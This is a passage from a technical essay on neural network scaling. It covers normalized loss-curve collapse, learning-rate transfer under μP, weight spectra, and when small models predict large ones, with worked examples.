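Take μ = ν = 0.5, which makes r = 1 and t\* = p. A quarter of the way through training, the normalized loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for every size. Now compare two models at the same number of tokens instead, one with p = 100 and one with p = 400, which is about twice as wide. The table gives their reducible losses (author's calculation):

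| Tokens t | p = 100 | p = 400 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

In this comparison the smaller model falls further and further behind in relative terms, as narrow networks did in 2023. But its run ends at t = 100, while the larger model's ends at t = 400. A quarter of the way through their respective runs, their losses are 0.30 and 0.15, and by the end both have fallen by a third, to 0.20 and 0.10. The same loss curves therefore show both the collapse and the separation.

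The cancellation occurs only if the training length grows with p at the right rate. If it grows too slowly, the parameter term becomes negligible and ℓ approaches x^(−μ), a curve set by training time alone. Qiu and colleagues liken this case to the infinite-width limit with fixed training time. If the training length grows too quickly, the parameter term dominates and ℓ flattens toward 1.

Any fixed multiple of t\* also gives a collapse, with a slightly different curve. Collapse can therefore show that data and parameters are growing in the right proportion, but not that each model trained for the compute-optimal length. If the loss contains more than two power-law terms, the collapse is generally exact only in the limit of large models.

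Subtracting the irreducible loss matters because it doesn't shrink with p, so leaving it in prevents the cancellation. If we left 0.1 of irreducible loss in the example, the normalized losses at a quarter of training would be 1.33 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger one (author's calculation). On CIFAR-5M, the curves matched best when Qiu and colleagues subtracted their estimate of L₀, and they no longer collapsed onto one another when the offset was far from that estimate.

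Learning-rate decay changes the average curves so much that the sum of power laws no longer fits them. To explain why the curves still collapse, Qiu and colleagues modeled the extra loss from minibatch noise as proportional to the current learning rate times the variance of the gradient. They found that this variance, divided by the reducible loss, depends on the fraction of training completed but barely on model size. Decay therefore bends the curves for all model sizes in the same way. With one fitted constant, their noise model accurately predicted CIFAR-5M loss curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. Its derivation assumes small gradient noise and slowly changing curvature, so its accuracy on real transformers is somewhat surprising.

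### Detecting bad scaling choices

Qiu and colleagues then deliberately worsened the scaling for the MLPs by replacing μP with a single learning rate for all widths, matched to μP at width 384. The normalized curves separated, even for the smaller networks, whose final losses were nearly the same under both rules. Comparing the shapes of the curves can therefore detect a scaling mismatch that is not apparent from the final losses.

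Raising the data exponent from 1.02 to 1.2 for the chess transformers made larger models train for too long relative to smaller ones. The final losses got only slightly worse, but the larger models' normalized curves shifted clearly downward because those models made more of their progress early in their runs.

The formula above shows why the curves are so sensitive. Suppose μ = ν = 0.5 and the data exponent is 1.2 instead of the optimal 1. A model with eight times as many parameters as the smallest one then has a reducible loss only 0.5 percent above the best possible for its computation. But its normalized loss at a quarter of training is 3.5 percent lower, at 1.448 instead of 1.5 (author's calculation).

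These families varied only in width. When Qiu and colleagues varied the depth of the chess transformers instead, the curves still roughly collapsed, with a small shift that they could not explain.

### Tests on larger models

Qiu and colleagues called for tests on larger models in which width, depth, batch size and weight decay change together. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They analyzed about 600 loss curves and found that the curves of different-sized models collapse if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter, and AdamW timescale.

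AdamW's weight decay gradually erases old updates, so the weights are in effect an average over recent ones. The timescale is the fraction of the run that this average covers,

B / (ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had nearly the same effect on the curve's shape if it changed the timescale by the same amount.

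The loss curves of Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models do not collapse onto one another. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions both trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 and 154 tokens per parameter (author's calculation), and their timescales also differed. Bergsma and colleagues then trained their own family, Celerity, in groups with 20, 80 or 234 tokens per parameter. The curves matched closely at 80. At 20 they differed slightly early on, probably because the learning rate's warm-up took up different fractions of the runs.

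At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training. Their training loss improved more than expected, but their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. The 2023 runs on repeated images had also shown a separation in training loss that did not carry over to new data. In a separate check at 80 tokens per parameter, the validation losses of four model sizes also fell on a common curve, except for the first few measurements.

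A smaller model also helped Bergsma and colleagues diagnose a faulty run. The loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model began to rise visibly only after 90 percent of training, but comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had left the expected curve at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations. The cause was a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier point, the larger model's loss closely followed the smaller one's curve.

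The same idea can predict a large model's final loss. A small model with matching settings supplies the normalized curve, and the predicted final loss is the number that best scales a partial run of the large model onto that curve. Using curves predicted from runs of 111-million-parameter models, Bergsma and colleagues could choose a nearly optimal weight decay for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 30 percent of training, and for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10 percent. So small models can be used to reliably predict the course of a larger model's training, even though the small models' loss is much higher.

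Their curves aligned best when they subtracted no irreducible loss, and they do not know why. Alignment without this subtraction is a less demanding test than Qiu and colleagues', because a large constant in both the numerator and denominator brings every curve closer to 1. In the earlier example, leaving in an irreducible loss of 1 gives normalized losses of 1.08 and 1.05, which differ by less than 4 percent even though the exact cancellation has failed (author's calculation).

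Many of these comparisons also provide little evidence about the effect of width alone. The models with 610 million, 1.7 billion and 3.3 billion parameters all have a width of 2,048 and differ in depth, while the Celerity models increase in both width and depth. The 111-million and 610-million-parameter models, however, have the same depth and differ in width, at 768 and 2,048 respectively.

Collapse also occurs in text-to-image models. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such models and estimated that about 200 image tokens per parameter was compute-optimal. They repeated the runs with four random seeds for models of 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, at a constant learning rate. The collapse deviation reached the noise floor within the first 15 percent of training and stayed at or below it. They take this as a sign that the models were at or near the compute-optimal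 training length, but other fixed ratios of tokens to parameters would also produce a collapse, as in Celerity. They also doubled the batch size whenever they doubled the number of parameters, so larger models trained on more data in about the same number of steps. Their experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when the number of steps grows with width.

### Learning rates for longer runs

A family of models can collapse only if its training settings suit every size and every training length. μP keeps the best learning rate roughly constant as width grows, but it has no rule for longer training. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, confirmed that the best learning rate for a short run was not the best for a long one. Their rule multiplies both the learning rate and the weight decay by √(b/d),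 where b and d are the factors by which the batch size and the number of training tokens change.

With four times the tokens and the same batch size, both settings are therefore halved. Their product falls to a quarter, which exactly offsets the extra tokens, so AdamW's timescale stays the same (author's calculation). Bergsma and colleagues found that keeping this timescale constant is one of the conditions necessary for collapse.

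Theorists have proved little about learning-rate transfer when width and training time grow together. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) studied a linear network with one trainable layer and a fixed dataset. They measured the extra loss from using the finite-width network's best learning rate in the infinite-width one, and compared it with the difference between the lowest losses the two networks can reach. They call transfer fast if the extra loss becomes negligible relative to that difference as width grows.

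For T training steps at width N, the ratio of the second effect to the first is of order T/√N. Under some conditions on the data, transfer is therefore fast if T grows more slowly than √N. Doubling the number of steps requires four times the width to keep the ratio constant (author's calculation).

The joint limit is harder to analyze than a fixed number of training steps because the loss that training can still remove from the infinitely wide network shrinks exponentially as T grows, and finite-width errors must shrink even faster.

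This theorem does not cover practical training runs. If parameters grow as N² and tokens grow in proportion, the number of steps grows as N² at a fixed batch size. Celerity's batch size grows as the square root of the number of tokens, so the number of steps would still grow as N if only width changed (author's calculation). The theorem gives a sufficient condition in a simple model, so transfer may well work beyond it, as experiments suggest.

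### The same curve but a different function

Two models with identical normalized loss curves compute different functions if their actual losses differ. In the earlier example, the larger model ends with half the reducible loss of the smaller one, a difference that the normalized curves don't show.

Even equal losses would not show that two models make the same predictions. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer on half of a test set and 0.4 on the other half, and a second model does the reverse. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.51, but they give different probabilities on every example (author's calculation). Qiu and colleagues compared only losses and gradient noise, so they could not detect such differences.

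Models with nearly equal losses can also work differently inside. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes language models that can pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, with a learned gate that decides when to stop. In one run, the model stopped using its loop, and the gate almost always stopped after the first pass. In two others, the gate stopped after the first pass only 11 and 14 percent of the time late in training. After about 2,000 steps, the first run had a loss of 2.38, and the other two had losses of 2.36 and 2.39.

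Particular abilities may also improve at a different rate from the loss. Chickering and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could recognize objects from their image models' internal features. For a given amount of computation, the best features came from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the 200 that minimized the loss. Judged by two common measures of image quality, it was best to increase data faster than parameters, but judged by two others, it was best to increase parameters faster. A family of models trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can therefore have matching loss curves while its models move closer to the optimum on one measure and further from it on another.

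Celerity's average accuracy on seven tests rose steadily with size, from 46 percent at 300 million parameters to 65 percent at 3.9 billion. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy fell from 61.2 percent at 500 million parameters to 47.9 percent at 900 million, then rose to 65.2 percent at 1.8 billion. Since random guessing gives about 50 percent, the dip may reflect a shift in how often the model answers yes more than a loss of reading ability. Someone with only the smaller model's BoolQ score and the collapsed loss curves would not have predicted the dip.

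## What a narrow network still predicts after the loss curves separate

After the losses of a narrow and a wide network separate, some of their other properties still agree, while others diverge even faster. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) compared small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 in μP with one of width 4,096, which stood in for infinite width. The gap in loss grew faster than t^0.6, where t is training time, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel grew roughly as t², so doubling the training time multiplied the first gap by more than 1.5 and the second by about 4 (author's calculation). The gap in sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, shrank toward zero.

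Sharpness limits the learning rate a network can use, as at the edge of stability. In μP, sharpness rose to about the same level at every width and stayed there, and the best learning rate was also the same at every width. In the NTK parameterization, wider networks had lower sharpness, and the best learning rate changed with width. This evidence is correlational, but a causal link is plausible. The agreement across widths in μP held only for the largest curvatures, since the smaller ones settled at lower values in narrower networks.

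### How the best learning rate can outlast the loss

Networks with very different losses can have the same best learning rate, and two eigenmodes are enough to show how. With a fixed kernel, each step multiplies the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The best η for a long run makes the errors in the modes with the largest and smallest eigenvalues shrink equally fast, which gives η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min).

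Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 in a wide network and 10.5 and 0.5 in a narrow one (author's calculation). Both pairs add up to 11, so the best learning rate is 2/11 for both networks. But each step multiplies the error by 0.82 in the wide network and by 0.91 in the narrow one. After 20 steps, the narrow network's squared error is nearly 70 times the wide network's.

Sakai and Imaizumi proved a general version of this for their linear network. In long runs, the shift in the best learning rate depends on the sum of the changes in the two extreme eigenvalues, while the change in the loss depends on a weighted difference between them. They also found an exception when all the positive eigenvalues are equal and the number of steps is fixed. The best learning rate then still converges as the network widens, but the extra loss from using the narrow network's best rate shrinks no faster than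 the gap between the best losses.

### Dominant directions of learning

Real networks learn in many more than two directions. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, split the improvement in the loss into contributions from separate directions. If a weight matrix has gradient G and a training step changes it by δW, the loss changes by approximately the sum of the eigenvalues of

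S = ½(GᵀδW + δWᵀG)

Each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction. Ghosh and colleagues sorted the eigenvalues by size, added up the largest k, and summed these totals over layers and training steps. They called the rest the residual. The approximation requires a smooth path, so they applied it to a running average of the weights, and the estimated loss then nearly matched the actual loss.

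The experiments used four-layer transformers trained on Wikitext-103 in μP with Adam, at widths from 128 to 2,048. With k = 60, the dominant part accounted for most of the improvement and was nearly the same at every width throughout training. The residual improved with width, especially late in training. But it varied little with the learning rate near the optimum, so it barely shifted the best learning rate. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at 2,048, even though the reducible loss was still falling as N^(−0.52).

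Sixty directions make up 47 percent of those available at width 128 but 3 percent at width 2,048 (author's calculation). When Ghosh and colleagues chose k separately for each width, the number of directions that agreed with the widest network grew with width, but less than proportionally.

The result concerns how much the loss improves in the dominant directions, which are recalculated at every step. Two networks could improve by the same amount in their top 60 directions while learning somewhat different things. Ghosh and colleagues also describe their evidence as qualitative, because measuring the convergence rates accurately would require a fine search over learning rates at every width.

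How much a narrow network predicts also depends on the optimizer. Muon makes the singular values of each matrix update, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, roughly equal. This spreads the improvement over more directions. With Muon, only about the top 10 directions agreed across widths, and on wide networks the learning rate tuned at width 128 did noticeably worse than the best one. Using a related optimizer, Dion, to equalize fewer directions made the learning rate transfer better.

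### Singular values of the weights

In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon looked for structure in the weight matrices that is stable across widths. At initialization, the singular values of a large random matrix fill a continuous band called the bulk. Training adds structured changes, and a strong enough change produces an outlier, a singular value outside the bulk.

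The simplest example is a symmetric random matrix whose eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2. Adding a single direction of strength γ creates an outlier eigenvalue at γ + 1/γ if γ is above 1, and none otherwise. A strength of 2 gives an outlier at 2.5, while a strength of 0.9 gives no visible one (author's calculation). A network can therefore learn something before any outlier appears.

In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the bulk barely moved, and a few outliers grew in much the same way at N = 256 and N = 2,048. Width 256 is therefore enough to predict the outliers' early growth. The runs lasted only 1,000 steps of 128 images, or about 2.6 passes through the data (author's calculation), so they don't show whether the agreement lasts.

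Lauditi and colleagues also studied deep linear networks in the proportional limit, where width affects the loss. In μP, the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel followed nearly the same path at every width, while in the NTK parameterization it depended strongly on width. This seems to conflict with the t² divergence that Noci and colleagues measured in convolutional networks.

A likely reason for the difference is the loss function. With squared loss, the sharpness of a nearly fitted network is essentially the top kernel eigenvalue, so both stay at the same level at the edge of stability. Cross-entropy, which Noci and colleagues used, adds a factor that depends on the network's confidence. For two classes and a single example, this factor is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Two networks can therefore have equal sharpness and very different kernels. For example, a kernel eigenvalue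 of 40 with a factor of 0.1 gives the same sharpness as an eigenvalue of 80 with a factor of 0.05 (author's calculation).

On larger tasks, the spectrum no longer consisted of a fixed bulk with a few outliers. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bulk shifted and developed a long tail. In GPT-style transformers trained on 4 billion tokens of C4, at widths from 192 to 1,536, training reshaped the whole spectrum. The theory assumes that the number of outputs stays fixed as the network widens, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10's ten classes. But the transformers had about 50,000 possible output tokens, many more than their width, so their updates involved too many directions to appear as a few outliers.

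Lauditi and colleagues offer a simple replacement, a linear network in which the number of outputs C grows in proportion to the width N and the input dimension D. After one training step of a two-layer version, the top of the spectrum still converges as the network widens, with a relative error of about

(D/N) [√χ + χ/(γ²(1 + √χ))]

where χ = C/D. With γ = 1 and a width ten times the input dimension, the error is 15 percent for χ = 1 and 33 percent for χ = 4 (author's calculation). More outputs therefore require more width. The calculation covers only a single step, so nobody yet has a theory of how these spectra develop over a full language-model run.

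### Easy and hard examples

Ghosh and colleagues also applied their decomposition to individual CIFAR-10 images, using two-layer networks. They gave each image a mean component index, the average rank of the directions that changed its loss. At width 128 the average index was about 13, so the networks learned most images through a few dominant directions. The images with the lowest indices were simple pictures of airplanes.

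Across widths and seeds, the set of easy images varied less than the set of hard ones, and narrow networks were the least consistent. On the easiest 25 percent of images, the best learning rate was almost the same at every width. On the hardest 5 percent, it fell as the network widened, so a learning rate that works well on average may be a poor choice if hard inputs matter most.

A narrow network can still give useful information about tasks it does badly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that small models' predictions on two reasoning benchmarks, HellaSwag and COPA, correlated strongly with those of large models, although the small models did no better than chance. On some test sets, the correlation was also high for individual examples.

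A small model's probabilities can correlate with a large model's even when their accuracies differ. Suppose a small model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the correct answers to three yes-or-no questions, and a large model assigns them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The two sets of probabilities are perfectly correlated, but the small model gets every question wrong and the large one gets two right (author's calculation).

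### Runs that split into two groups

All of these comparisons, like the 1/N theory, assume that networks of the same width stay close to a single path. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this assumption by training up to 250 networks per setting from different random seeds. On several tasks, the results fell into two separate groups.

The clearest case is a grammar task in which transformers turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. Every question in the training data fits two rules, one that moves the sentence's main verb (a hierarchical rule) and one that moves its first verb (a linear rule). On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent and one that follows the linear rule scores 0.

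Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size. The three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent, applying neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0, so the larger networks were individually more consistent but disagreed more with one another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity with strings of parentheses. The training data fit both a rule that checks for proper nesting and one that only counts opening and closing parentheses, and accuracy on unseen strings shows which rule a network learned.

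The grammar experiment varied depth, but an addition experiment varied width as well. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest width, no network succeeded. From two attention heads (width 128) upward, some networks succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually. The most common result, however, jumped abruptly from failure to success, so anyone who trained one network per width could have mistaken a gradual change in probability for a sharp threshold.

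In a counting task, average accuracy fell as networks got wider over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, though the successful runs did not get worse. Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate for all sizes in that task, so μP might give a different result.

The split also appears in a continuous loss on the addition, grammar and multiple-choice tasks, so it is not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. In the multiple-choice experiment, the last attention layer and output layer of a language model with 500 million parameters were reset at random, and 80 copies were trained further. Some copies learned the answer format and others did not. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so comparing losses would not have revealed the split. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy learned the format.

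Some splits between networks are differences in timing, so two networks can disagree completely at one training step and agree later. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds of each of five Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared suddenly, but at very different points in training for different models. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Copying a few attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability.

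### Why a mean and a variance are not enough

Suppose 80 percent of networks score 100 and the rest score 0. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 40, but no network scores near 80. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 31 percent of networks above the maximum score (author's calculation).

Ensembling can completely hide a minority of networks that get every question wrong. If four networks in five assign the correct answer a logit of +4 on every question and the fifth assigns it −4, the average logit is +2.4 and the ensemble scores 100 percent (author's calculation).

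The 1/N rule for variance also fails here. Let x be an early random difference between the strengths of rule A and rule B, with mean 0.05 and variance 1/N. Suppose training amplifies x until the network follows A if x was positive and B if it was negative. Count A as 1 and B as 0 (author's calculation):

| Width N | Share following A | Variance of the outcome | 1/N rule, starting from N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
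| 100 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 400 | 84% | 0.134 | 0.053 |
| 1,600 | 97.7% | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 6,400 | 99.997% | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

The variance falls too slowly at first and then much too quickly. If the mean were zero, half of the networks would follow each rule at every width. The mean could also change sign with width, in which case most narrow networks would follow the rule that wide networks do not follow. If the order of the training data affects which rule a network follows, networks can remain split between the rules even at infinite width.

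### Testing a narrow network as a stand-in

No comparison among narrow networks can establish that they predict a wide one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about small models in general, and adds that they can't be used to study a behavior that appears only above their size. A test therefore needs at least one wide network that the experimenter sets aside until the end:

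1. Train networks of several widths in μP with γ fixed, using several seeds per width and the same data order. Tune each width well, and set the widest one aside.
2. At several points in training, compare individual predictions between successive widths. Include inputs on which plausible rules disagree, and look at every seed instead of only the average.
3. Average the outputs of networks of the same width to separate variance from bias.
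4. At each of these times, fit L(N) = C N^(−β) + D to the narrower widths.
5. Predict the result for the widest network, and compare the error with the size of the effect you want to study.

A badly tuned narrow network can exaggerate the effect of width, so tuning comes first. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the share of random settings that gave close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9 percent for language models with 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent for those with 134 million. With 16 random tries, the chance of missing all the good settings is 27 percent for the small model and 0.5 percent for the large one (author's calculation). Lourie and colleagues needed about 256 settings per size to get an accurate scaling law. They fitted it on models with up to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 to 134 million, and kept 268 million for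 the final test.

The following losses are invented to illustrate the fit (author's calculation). Widths 128, 256 and 512 are available for fitting, and width 2,048 is held out.

| Steps | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | Fitted β | Predicted, N = 2,048 | Measured, N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.520 | 3.510 | 3.505 | 1.00 | 3.501 | 3.501 |
| 10,000 | 2.660 | 2.600 | 2.560 | 0.58 | 2.516 | 2.518 |
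| 100,000 | 2.400 | 2.300 | 2.220 | 0.32 | 2.105 | 2.160 |

The first two predictions are good, even though the losses have clearly separated by 10,000 steps. The third is wrong: the fit predicts that widening the network from 512 to 2,048 will lower the loss by 0.115, but the loss falls by only 0.060. This error can't be detected from how well the fit matches the narrow widths, because three constants can match three points exactly. Even with more points, different exponents can fit the measured range almost equally well and extrapolate differently, as *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) shows.

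The other steps help diagnose the failure. If averaging four networks of width 512 lowers their final loss from 2.220 to 2.205, an infinite ensemble would reach 2.200. Of the 0.060 gap between a single narrow network and the wide one, 0.020 is then variance and 0.040 is bias. If the typical difference in logits between successive widths shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 at 10,000 steps but stays at 0.9 at 100,000, the late predictions are not yet converging, which gives a reason to distrust the fit even before the wide network is trained.

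Extrapolation can fail this way when the narrow networks have reached their loss floors but the wide one has not. In the earlier random-feature example, the loss at t = 64,000 halves each time the width quadruples, up to 1,600. Extending this power law to width 6,400 gives a loss of 0.0125, but even an infinitely wide network has a loss of 0.025 at that time (author's calculation).

Extrapolation also amplifies noise in the measured losses. If the final loss at width 512 were 2.225 instead of 2.220, the predicted loss at width 2,048 would rise by 0.022, and the estimated loss at infinite width would rise by 0.10, twenty times the original change (author's calculation). Lourie and colleagues likewise found that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they recommend using small models mainly for qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs improves more with size.

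When networks of the same width may follow different rules, the experimenter should count how many follow each rule instead of averaging their scores. In an invented example, 18 of 20 networks follow rule A at width 128, 15 at 256, 11 at 512 and only 2 at 2,048. These counts suggest a reversal as width grows, but with only one network per width, there is a 37 percent chance that all three narrow networks follow A and show no trend. If a fifth of networks follow a second rule, the experimenter needs 14 seeds for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (author's calculation).

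Suppose an ability appears in none of the 20 networks at each of the three narrow widths, but in 14 of 20 at width 2,048. The narrow networks show no trend to extrapolate. At each narrow width, zero successes in 20 runs is compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 percent (author's calculation), but this result can't be used to predict the rate in wider networks.

Passing the test supports extrapolation only over a similar range. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks in μP on a synthetic task and found that the best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, so the value that suited narrower networks was clearly worse for wider ones. Holding out width 2,048 would not have revealed this shift.
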